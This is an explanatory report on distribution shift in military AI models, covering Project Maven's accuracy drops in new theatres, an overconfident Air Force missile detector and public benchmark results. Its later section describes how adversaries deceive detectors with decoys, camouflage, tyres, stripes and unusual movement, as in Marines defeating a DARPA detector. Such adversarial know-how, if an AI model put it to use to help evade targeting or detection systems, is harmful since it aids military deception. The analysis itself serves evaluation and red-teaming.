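# Distribution shift in military and strategic AI: how changes of theatre, adversary, doctrine and data defeat validated models

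## What is distribution shift, and what does it mean to say a military model has been validated?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Hospitals, banks and car makers all face it, but armed forces have a worse problem than most. They use models to find vehicles in satellite and drone images, to pick signs of an attack out of intelligence feeds and, more recently, to draft and compare plans. Testers check such a model against particular terrain, sensors, enemy equipment and enemy habits. A war can change any of these, and the enemy changes some of them on purpose, so the test results may no longer show how well the model performs. The problem extends beyond imagery. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues,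 2024), a study of what AI cannot do by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, devotes a whole volume to distribution shift in cybersecurity data.

### How a model learns, and what a test score measures

Most target-recognition models are trained by supervised learning. People collect examples, such as images of vehicles, and label each with the right answer ("tank", "truck", "nothing of interest"). A training program runs the examples through a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this until the error stops falling. Nobody specifies what a tank looks like, so the function comes to rely on whatever correlated with the label in the examples. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025)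 notes that developers typically do not know beforehand which correlations those will be. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the model may treat sand as evidence of a tank.

A model can also score well on its training examples by memorising their chance details, so developers hold some examples back for testing. The guidebook gives 10 to 30 per cent as the common share for this test set, which must not be used in training. Developers then use the model's error on the test set to estimate its error on new data.

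A test score is an average over examples drawn from a distribution, p_test(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting input x with right answer y. As the number of examples grows, the score settles towards the true average under p_test. If the distribution in the field, p_use(x, y), is not similar to p_test, the average there may differ from the test score, however many test examples are used.

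A bigger test does not correct for unrepresentative test data. Suppose a detector finds 360 of 400 test targets, or 90%. The statistical margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and with 4,000 targets it shrinks to about one. But the margin covers only chance variation in sampling. If all 4,000 images date from summer, it applies only to performance in summer. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the Department of Defense, explains that more samples reduce variance, but only more varied samples reduce bias. It adds that in contested settings the true distribution is often unknown, which makes the bias hard to quantify.

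### Recall, precision, calibration and ground truth

Every score depends on ground truth, meaning what was actually there, established independently of the model. Machine-learning engineers often use the term more loosely for the labels in the dataset, as the Department of Defense guidebook does in its glossary. But if an analyst labelled a blurred image by looking only at that image, a high score shows that the model agrees with the analyst, who may have been wrong.

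Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real. Lowering the threshold at which a model reports a detection usually raises recall and lowers precision, so neither figure means much alone. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is less informative than either when targets are rare. In the guidebook's example, a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" is 99.99999% accurate but useless.

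Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to detections, about 80% of them are real. An officer who uses the confidence figure to decide whether to send a second drone to check depends on calibration, regardless of the model's recall.

All of these measure the model's performance on a dataset. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A detector can find 90% of the vehicles in individual images and still be slow to report an important column of vehicles.

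### Four ways the data can change

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting up the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, compactly sets out the standard definitions of distribution shift, which classify shifts by which probabilities change and which stay fixed. In these definitions, p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how common each class is, p(y|x) is the probability of each class given the input, and p(x|y) is how inputs are distributed within a class.

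**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. An example is using a detector trained on summer images in snow. A tank under snow is still a tank, so the correct labels have not changed, but the model approximates them well only where it had training examples. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. It adds that even a sensor software update can shift the data.

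**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, if the enemy pulls most of its armour out of a district and leaves the civilian trucks behind, tanks become rarer but look the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a medical example in which diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many people are ill but not the symptoms of the illness. A vehicle causes its image in the same way. Label shift also changes p(y|x) indirectly, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a tank where tanks are rare. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the other common name, prior probability shift, and describes the difference from covariate shift as subtle.

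**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x) while, in the strict definition, p(x) stays the same. Suppose that 95 of every 100 radar tracks with a certain signature used to be armed drones. The enemy then replaces half of the armed drones with cheap decoys that give the same return. The radar picture looks the same and the model still reports 95% confidence, but fewer than half of the tracks are now armed drones. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what a supervised model estimates. The inputs don't reveal the change, so somebody has to examine wreckage or learn of the decoys another way.

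**Adversarial shift** is any shift, whether in p(x), p(y) or p(y|x), that an opponent causes in order to make the model err. A crew changes p(x) when it drapes its vehicle in netting cut to break up the outline that a detector relies on. The decoys described above are both an adversarial shift and a concept shift. The National Academies point out that camouflage and deception can also corrupt training data, and so affect the next version of a model as well as the current one. Unlike a natural cause such as snow, an opponent may deliberately seek out the inputs that a model handles worst, which is one reason Brown and colleagues want evaluators to report worst-case performance beside the average.

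Real changes usually combine these types of shift. When a force moves to another theatre (the region in which a campaign is fought), the terrain and the mix of vehicles change. Pickup trucks, harmless in the last theatre, may also now often belong to a militia.

Many of the patterns a military model learns come from how the enemy is organised. Doctrine is the set of principles and routines by which a force organises, moves, communicates and fights. Force structure is the number and type of units in a force, their equipment and the headquarters they report to. Both leave traces in data because people who follow the same routine do similar things in the same order. Vehicles on a march keep a set spacing, air-defence vehicles park near the headquarters they protect, and fuel trucks and radio traffic may build up before an attack. A warning model trained on years of such records has partly learned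 the enemy's routine. If the enemy then starts ordering radio silence before attacks, a quiet network changes from weak evidence of peace to weak evidence of a coming attack.

### One detector, two base rates

Label shift can cause serious damage even when the model gets no worse. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the vehicles that are not targets, and it scans 20,000 vehicles in each of two districts.

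| | 1 vehicle in 20 is a target | 1 vehicle in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 1,000 | 20 |
| Targets found | 900 | 18 |
| False alarms | 190 | about 200 |
| Precision | 83% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |

With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of targets among the vehicles, the general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A detection multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by r/f, the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, which here is 90. Odds of 1 to 19 become 90 to 19, so an analyst is right to trust about five detections in six. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they become 90 to 999, and the analyst faces about eleven false alarms for every real target detected. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both columns, and accuracy is slightly higher where targets are rarer.

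Calibration fails along with precision. If the model attached 83% confidence to its detections, it was well calibrated in the first district and is far too confident in the second. In principle, anyone who knows the new share of targets can rescale the confidence figures, and Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate that share from the model's own outputs, without new labels. But their method assumes that p(x|y) has not changed, and an enemy who brings in decoys or new camouflage at the same time breaks that assumption.

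Readers of a test report therefore need to know the share of targets in the test set as well as the precision. That share is often far higher than in the field, since images of empty road are of little use for training a detector to find tanks.

### What "validated" can mean

"Validation" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, validation data are examples that developers use to tune a model while building it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, specifies that validation data come from the same population as the training data. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform under other conditions. For stronger evidence, the manual requires an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes some examples unlike the training data.

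In defence testing, validation is a judgement about whether a model represents the world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that follows, and Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 ties it to "a specific intended use". A claim that a model is validated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use and the conditions. However, according to the Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025, no published procedures yet existed for validating and accrediting machine-learning models. The 2024 manual does not cover generative AI, including the language models behind newer planning tools.

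The finished validation claim is a validation envelope, which states the conditions under which test evidence supports using a model and the model's performance in each. Brown and colleagues ask for essentially this when they write that evaluators must tell operators the conditions under which they tested a model.

A single overall score cannot predict how a model will perform when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of targets in open country and 50% in forest, and that one test target in nine stood in forest. Its overall recall is 90%. In a theatre where half the targets are in forest, recall drops to 72.5%, although the model performs in each kind of terrain exactly as it did in the test. Someone with the separate figures for open country and forest could have predicted the drop.

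The example also separates two failures that look alike. The forest was inside the envelope, and the detector performed poorly there. The Arctic would have been outside the envelope, because nobody had tested the detector there and there was no evidence of whether it would do well or badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes a similar distinction for self-driving cars, using the operational design domain, the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car may still misread the sign because the training images included too few examples or because the training process failed to capture it. A design domain can include conditions that nobody ever tested, because it records what designers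 intend, whereas an envelope can include only what the tests support.

A model used outside its envelope needs new tests before anyone relies on it, and perhaps new training data. If it instead performed poorly inside its envelope, the defect is known or can be found, and users can work around it if the test report disclosed it.

The performance envelope of a machine-learning system is harder to define than that of most engineered systems. The Department of Defense research and engineering office notes that testers can cover a complex system only if they can describe its envelope well enough to interpolate between test points. Machine-learning systems may respond chaotically to small changes in input, and no underlying theory predicts how they will perform between those points. For example, good results at 25°C and −5°C make good results at 10°C likely, but not certain.

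### Why war is harder than most civilian uses

Training examples of enemy equipment are scarce. An army can photograph its own tanks from every angle in every season, but it may have only a handful of usable images of an opponent's newest launcher. *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), a Marine Corps officer's account of AI on the battlefield, describes many AI systems as fragile when their data are too few or tainted. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic images, but a model trained on them will work in the field only if they share the relevant correlations with real ones. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends checking that synthetic and real images are statistically similar and then watching for divergence, which still requires some real images.

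Ground truth also comes late or never. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but after a strike behind enemy lines there may be only another overhead image, with nobody on the ground to check whether the target was a plywood decoy. This problem is worse for recall than for precision. In the second district of the worked example, checking precision requires establishing the truth about some 218 flagged vehicles, while checking recall requires finding the 2 missed targets among 19,782 unflagged vehicles that nobody had a reason to look at again. A force may therefore have a fair idea of how often its detector raises false alarms and almost no idea of how many targets the detector misses.

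The opponent also reacts. The guidebook lists adversary responses to one's own tactics among the causes of declining performance, along with new missions and general changes in the world. Some civilian systems also face opponents, such as spammers and card fraudsters, who adapt constantly. But the companies that fight them see millions of cases and soon hear from customers about many of the mistakes, so they can retrain on recent, labelled examples. An army whose detector leads to successful strikes gives the enemy a strong reason to change whatever revealed its vehicles, and may have few labelled examples of the new behaviour when the enemy changes it.

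## How far does accuracy fall when the theatre or the sensor changes?

In three public military cases, a vision model's accuracy fell to 30% or less after a change of theatre or sensor. Controlled experiments on public data show losses of 3 to 26 percentage points. The military figures come from interviews and speeches, without sample sizes or definitions, so they show that very large falls happen but are a poor guide to how large the next one will be.

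### Maven in Somalia, Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine

Two of the three cases belong to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Much of the public record on its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed its staff for a book. An excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), reports that the project's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed minimally tested systems into active wars. He argued that nothing else would improve them or teach troops to use them. The argument has some force, since the team found the Pentagon's stored drone footage unusable and had to collect its own. But it meant that troops were the first to learn how a model performed in a new theatre, while they were trying to fight with it.

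Project Maven's software was first used in Somalia in 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so the marker on an object flickered as the model found it in one frame and missed it in the next. The software also marked far too much, and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses. Analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood drone-video analysis to work beside them and adjust how the detections appeared on screen. Eventually, during a live raid, the software marked a person in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

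Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an early account, gives a much higher figure of about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. Both figures could be true, because "accuracy", when left undefined, could mean either recall or precision. A model that finds 80 of 100 objects but also marks 100 things that are not there has 80% recall and 44% precision.

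In Afghanistan the following year, the software still mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, but it improved. *Point, click, destroy* puts its success rate there at 70%. In the Philippines, the rate dropped to 30%. Manson told The Wire China, a news site, that it was 30% or lower, and that the objects were different and the background was largely green.

This is the most direct comparison of two theatres in the public record, but the objects and the background changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Neither account reports the number of images, how "success" was defined, or whether the same version of the model ran in both countries.

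If "success" meant recall, the model missed most of what it should have found. If it meant precision, rarer targets could explain the whole drop. A precision of 70% means odds of 7 to 3 that a detection is real, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7, so the odds fell by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. With recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged, precision would fall this much if the odds of a given object being a target were 5.4 times lower in the Philippines. Manson describes software that could not recognise things, which suggests that recall did fall. The published figures are not enough to work out how many of the 40 points came from each cause.

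In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models were not adapted to the snow or the large numbers of tanks in Ukraine in the first weeks after the February 2022 invasion. She told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and that the models could not distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage.

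The metric is missing here too. Computer-vision engineers often score detectors by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds. A usable detector can score around 50% on it, so a score of 30% would not mean that the model found three tanks in ten. The fall from the earlier level is more informative than the score, but the earlier level for Ukraine is not public.

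### Soldiers and software looking for the same tanks

In the best-known comparison of Maven with people, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. The figures come from the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that used Maven to support Ukraine. Bloomberg published them in 2024, and York (2024) repeats them in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. The corps knew the software well. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how it had developed the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see and act on detections, through its Scarlet Dragon exercises.

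The comparison lacks a figure for soldiers in snow, which hides tanks from people too. If the soldiers' accuracy fell to 54% on the same images, the gap between people and software would still be 24 points, and the images would be a more likely cause of Maven's drop than its training data. If their accuracy stayed at 84%, the model would have a serious weakness that people do not share.

York's account also omits the sample size, the model version, and how often either side mistook something else for a tank. If each side had been tested on 100 tanks, the margin of error on the 24-point gap would be about 12 points. With 30 tanks each, it would be about 22 points, almost as large as the gap.

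Maven's staff objected to such contests for a different reason. Manson told The Wire China that the staff lacked a human baseline for a long time and doubted that one would be fair, because software can search areas too vast for any analyst to cover and pass on what it finds for a person to check. Software can also be faster. In one case in *Point, click, destroy*, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven took less than a second when it was later run on the same video.

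But a wide search helps only if people can keep up with checking the detections. The same review reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over 100 square kilometres, that is 1,000 false detections. If the area contained 50 tanks and the model found 60% of them, analysts would have to pick out 30 real tanks from 1,030 markers.

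### The Air Force's missile detector

The third case is a US Air Force test from 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, gives the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25%, but it reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, as quoted in Military Times.

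The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them lowered accuracy. Simpson gave round numbers, with no count of images and no accuracy figure for the original sensor. Military Times overstates the result by placing the 25% figure in "real conditions", because this was a trial of an experimental system that had not been fielded.

The confidence figure is the more worrying of the two. An officer who took it at face value would expect nine detections in ten to be real and would get one in four. Poor calibration of this kind is a normal consequence of how many classifiers calculate confidence. The network gives each class k a score z_k, and the standard formula, called softmax, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

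p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, "missile" and "no missile", a lead of 2.2 in the score is enough for 90% confidence. The formula uses only the differences between scores, not how closely the image resembles the training images, and an unfamiliar view can produce a lead of 2.2 as easily as a familiar one. It is not public whether the Air Force program used this formula, but the program behaved as one would expect if it did.

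### What the new conditions do to an image

A model trained on images of desert may learn to rely on the sharp outline of a dark vehicle against pale sand, as well as on the sand itself. That outline is fainter against jungle. Snow covers part of the vehicle and softens its edges, and crews can use netting to do the same. These are covariate shifts, so training on enough correctly labelled images of the new conditions should restore most of the lost accuracy.

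Viewing angle changes which parts of a vehicle the sensor records at all. For a camera looking down at an angle δ below the horizontal, a vehicle of height h and length l that faces the camera shows roughly

visible height = h cos δ

visible length = l sin δ

To a camera pointing 20 degrees below the horizontal, a launcher 3 metres high and 7 metres long appears 2.8 metres high and 2.4 metres long. At 80 degrees, it appears 0.5 metres high and 6.9 metres long. The wheels, doors and missile profile almost disappear, and the roof, barely visible before, fills the image. Very few of the features that a model learned from the oblique view remain visible, which fits the Air Force result even without a change of sensor.

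Resolution sets a harder limit, because retraining can teach a model to use the detail in a new sensor's images but cannot supply detail that the sensor never recorded. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 270 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, but about 25 in an image with 1-metre pixels, where its turret may be only two or three pixels across. This difference matters for a programme like Maven, which began with drone video and later added satellite images.

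The turretless tanks in Ukraine pose a different problem from snow. A commander needs to know that a burnt-out hull is a wreck, but a model with no such class must either ignore the hull or report a tank. If it ignores the hull, nobody can use it to confirm a kill. If it reports a tank, it inflates the count of enemy armour and may prompt a second strike on a destroyed vehicle. The error also grows during a campaign, even if the model and the weather stay the same, because wrecks accumulate and make up a growing share of the tank-shaped objects on the ground. Fixing it requires a new label category as well as more pictures.

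### Controlled experiments

Public datasets let researchers change fewer things at a time and report the sample. The classic military example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles collected by a US defence research programme in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes gathered along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. Its users distinguish standard operating conditions, in which the test images closely resemble the training images, from extended operating conditions, in which the radar points down at a different angle or the vehicles carry different equipment.

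Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, trained a network on 2,747 images of ten vehicle types, taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal. It correctly classified 99.1% of 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees. In an extended test with four vehicle types, training on images taken at 17 degrees and testing on images taken at 30 degrees gave 96.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell less when the vehicles' version and equipment changed, staying close to 99%.

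The loss of three points is much smaller than the Air Force's result, but it understates the effect of the angle. The error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.9% to 3.9%, even though choosing among four types is easier than choosing among ten. One reason is that radar shadows, which networks can use to recognise a vehicle's shape, get shorter as the angle gets steeper. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow h / tan δ long at depression angle δ, so a vehicle 3 metres high casts a shadow of 9.8 metres at 17 degrees, 11.2 metres at 15 and only 5.2 metres at 30.

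MSTAR also has a flaw that makes its standard test too easy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the ground around the vehicles in these images is correlated with vehicle type. They measured how much each region of an image contributed to a network's answer and found that networks were using the ground as well as the target. Some of the 99% therefore comes from recognising the site where a vehicle stood, which would not help in another country. A model could do well on MSTAR and still fail as Maven did in the Philippines.

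The standard public test for differences between regions is the satellite-image part of WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021). It uses images from the Functional Map of the World dataset, and a model must assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as an airport or a military facility. The models were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. *WILDS* reports their accuracy both overall and in the worst of five world regions.

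| Accuracy of the standard model | Test images from before 2013 | Test images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| All regions together | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% |

The first row shows a loss of under 7 points over a few years, but in Africa, the worst region, the loss was 26 points. Only 1,582 of the 76,863 training images, about 2%, came from Africa, so the model had few examples to draw on when the images there changed. A move to a new theatre would be a harder test, because every region in this one was also in the training data. However, the images show whole scenes of buildings and land, so the numbers do not transfer directly to finding vehicles.

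Larger models trained on broader data cope somewhat better. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, started with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and trained it further on the same satellite images. Its accuracy was about 68% on images from the training years and about 40% in the worst region on later ones. Pretraining raised both scores but left roughly the same gap between them. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these scores are out of date. A force buying a newer model should ask the supplier whether the gap has narrowed, with results broken down by region.

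### What retraining recovered

The US targeting cell for Ukraine responded by quickly obtaining more satellite images, including many of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. It asked the companies behind the algorithms, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to retrain them overnight. Manson told The Wire China that scores "started to come back up", but that this took time. She gave no figures for the recovery.

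"Overnight" describes one round of retraining, but the whole recovery took longer. According to Kraus, the corps had resolved some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians by May. That was more than two months after the invasion, and a force most needs its detector to work in the opening weeks. Labelling is one reason for such delays. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

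The column of vehicles was a convenient but narrow source of examples. Tanks queuing on a road in late winter look alike, but they look different from tanks dispersed under trees in June. How the team measured the recovery is not public, but if it also used images of the column for this, the new scores would be weak evidence of accuracy on other tanks.

In 2024, two years after the emergency effort, Bloomberg published tank recognition figures of 60% overall and 30% in snow. If the corps measured them near the date of publication, retraining had raised ordinary tank recognition to a moderate level but left recognition in snow at the top of the range from the first weeks of the war. If the figures are older, they do not measure the performance of later versions.

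*Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021–22 the team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The review gives no criterion for the cut, and the discarded algorithms may have covered objects of no interest there. Picking the best scorers from many candidates is sensible, but their scores then overstate their accuracy. If all 1,500 had a true success rate of 50% and the team tested each on 100 images, about 26 would score 61% or more by luck, assuming their errors were independent. Only a second test on new images would show whether the chosen two dozen were better than the rest.

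Target counts cannot replace the missing accuracy figures, because they don't show how many detections were wrong or how many targets the models missed. Kraus gives a record of 267 points of interest in one day in Ukraine, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Those totals also depend on how many data feeds the platform combines, how fast people approve targets and how many weapons are available.

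To prepare Maven for a war over Taiwan, the United States began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. The resulting models have recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Engineers were also moving models from satellite images to cameras on small drone boats, where a splash of seawater on a single lens can make the software lose the ship it is tracking. Adding a second lens might help with this problem, which training on more pictures of destroyers does not address.

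Officials told Manson that lower accuracy is acceptable in a naval war with China because a missed shot would hit water rather than the civilians it might hit in a city. Manson told Bateman that this reasoning assumes commercial ships have had time to leave and anything still in the area is hostile. American ships would be there too, and a model that can detect ships but not identify them cannot distinguish American ships from Chinese ones.

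## What happens when the adversary sets out to deceive the model?

An opponent can deceive a target-recognition model by hiding real targets, which lowers recall, or by creating false ones, which lowers precision. Russia has done both in its war with Ukraine, using tyres on bombers, stripes on trucks, unarmed drones and mannequins. Public accounts describe what people saw and what experts think it was for, but not how much it affected any model. The only measured result comes from a game that eight US Marines played against a robot.

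### Hiding targets and creating false ones

Hiding a target usually causes a covariate shift, which retraining on labelled pictures of the disguise can largely undo.

The effect of a false target depends on what the sensor records. If a decoy differs from the real thing in the sensor's data, it is an unfamiliar kind of non-target, and the model can learn to reject it. If the data show no difference, the decoy causes a concept shift. Suppose a raid contains only armed drones and decoys, and a sensor reading x is equally likely from either. Bayes' rule then gives

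p(armed | x) = p(armed) / (p(armed) + p(decoy))

which is simply the share of armed drones in the raid. Retraining can correct the model's confidence, but no amount of it will separate the two kinds of drone on that sensor. Perfect concealment has the same effect. If a truck under a net looks exactly like a bush, some pictures of bushes now contain trucks, and nothing in the pictures shows which.

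An opponent who hides targets and also plants decoys forces a trade-off on the defender, because a detection threshold low enough to find the hidden targets also lets in more decoys.

An enemy can also move its forces to wherever the model is weakest. The detector in the first section's example found 95% of targets in open country but only 50% in forest. An enemy who notices that vehicles under trees survive will move as many as possible into the forest, and recall will fall towards 50%. If r_c is the recall in condition c and w_c is that condition's share of the test set, the test measures the average recall, Σ w_c r_c. An enemy who can choose the condition pushes recall towards the lowest r_c. The only limit is how freely the enemy can choose, since tanks sometimes have to cross open ground.

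An opponent can deceive a model without knowing how it works. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones, which makes it hard to reverse engineer. Russian crews may therefore be able to learn little beyond which vehicles the drones hit. But disguises are easy to try. If each one independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 88%. Recognising the one that works is harder, since a truck may also survive because no drone came.

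Published research on civilian models shows that changing an object's appearance can produce a specific wrong answer. The National Academies cite a demonstration in which a classifier classified an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They list camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to attack a military model without access to its software.

### Eight Marines and a robot

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story of the Marines in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the detector came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. Business Insider reports that a DARPA team spent six days with a group of Marines, using them to improve the system. The Marines then put the robot in the middle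 of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being noticed.

Eight Marines tried to get past a DARPA system for detecting people, and it detected none of them. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) quotes a book in which Phil Root, DARPA's deputy director, describes the result. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept forward under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and walked behind its branches. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that the developers had trained the algorithm to detect people walking, which is likely why it failed. A somersaulting Marine is in plain view but moves unlike anyone in such training data. The box hides the person completely, though a human sentry would be suspicious of a box creeping across a traffic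 circle.

Zero detections in eight attempts is a small sample, but it does set a limit on how good the detector could have been. If the attempts were independent, the highest recall consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level solves

(1 − r)⁸ = 0.05

which gives about 31%. Counting each pair of Marines as one attempt leaves six attempts and raises the limit to 39%. The story lacks a baseline, the detection rate for Marines who simply walked up, so it does not show how far recall fell.

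The game was also artificial. There was no shooting, no person was watching the video alongside the software, and a soldier under fire would not choose to somersault for 300 metres. Still, the detector had six days of observing the same people, and it failed once they stopped helping it and tried to beat it. They found several ways to do so within a day. The National Academies recommend this kind of exercise, called red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy and look for a system's weaknesses. They also quote the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires evaluation under realistic conditions "including potential adversary action".

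### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, observers noticed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that long-range drones had attacked several times. Later pictures showed tyres on other types of aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare infrared images of a target with a stored library. Ukraine had begun to receive or use such missiles at about that time. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

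The War Zone considers a remark by Schuyler Moore to be confirmation of its explanation. Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told a panel in 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark is an informed one about computer vision in general, but she named no model and gave no detection rate, and the remark doesn't establish what Russia intended. Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, was more careful in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, saying the tyres were "presumably" there to defeat whatever was targeting the bombers.

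The two officials and The War Zone may also have had different technology in mind. A missile can match a camera image against stored ones without using a trained neural network. Tyres could defeat either the missile or a satellite-image classifier without affecting the other.

### Striped trucks

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes. Ukrainian drones were then attacking supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, compared the stripes to dazzle camouflage, the geometric patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War. It soon found a picture of a truck with black and white swirls instead. The swirls could mean that crews had already given up on stripes, or only that another unit had painted its trucks differently.

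Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database "would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin's Radionavigation Laboratory agreed that the paint may work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the training images. His laboratory's note, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that a model relies on very specific features to recognise an object. Both men were reasoning from how classifiers generally work, and neither reported a test on striped trucks. It is not publicly known whether the drones' training data lacked such patterns.

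Ukrainian analysts dismissed the idea, according to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*. They said dazzle paint was meant to mislead optical rangefinders, worked only for large ships at long distances, and made almost no sense against algorithms, which operate on quite different principles. But a pattern designed to fool a rangefinder can still disturb a classifier for a different reason. A better objection, from the Ukrainian publication Defense Express as quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, is that the paint will probably make little difference if a human operator is choosing the target, and an operator with a thermal camera may not even notice it.

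Comparing the share of striped trucks that the drones hit with the share of plain trucks hit on the same roads would help to settle this. Vesti.bg reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but no public count covers the trucks that got through. Even a full comparison would measure the operator and the software together, since Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Brave1 also said that it was adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics.

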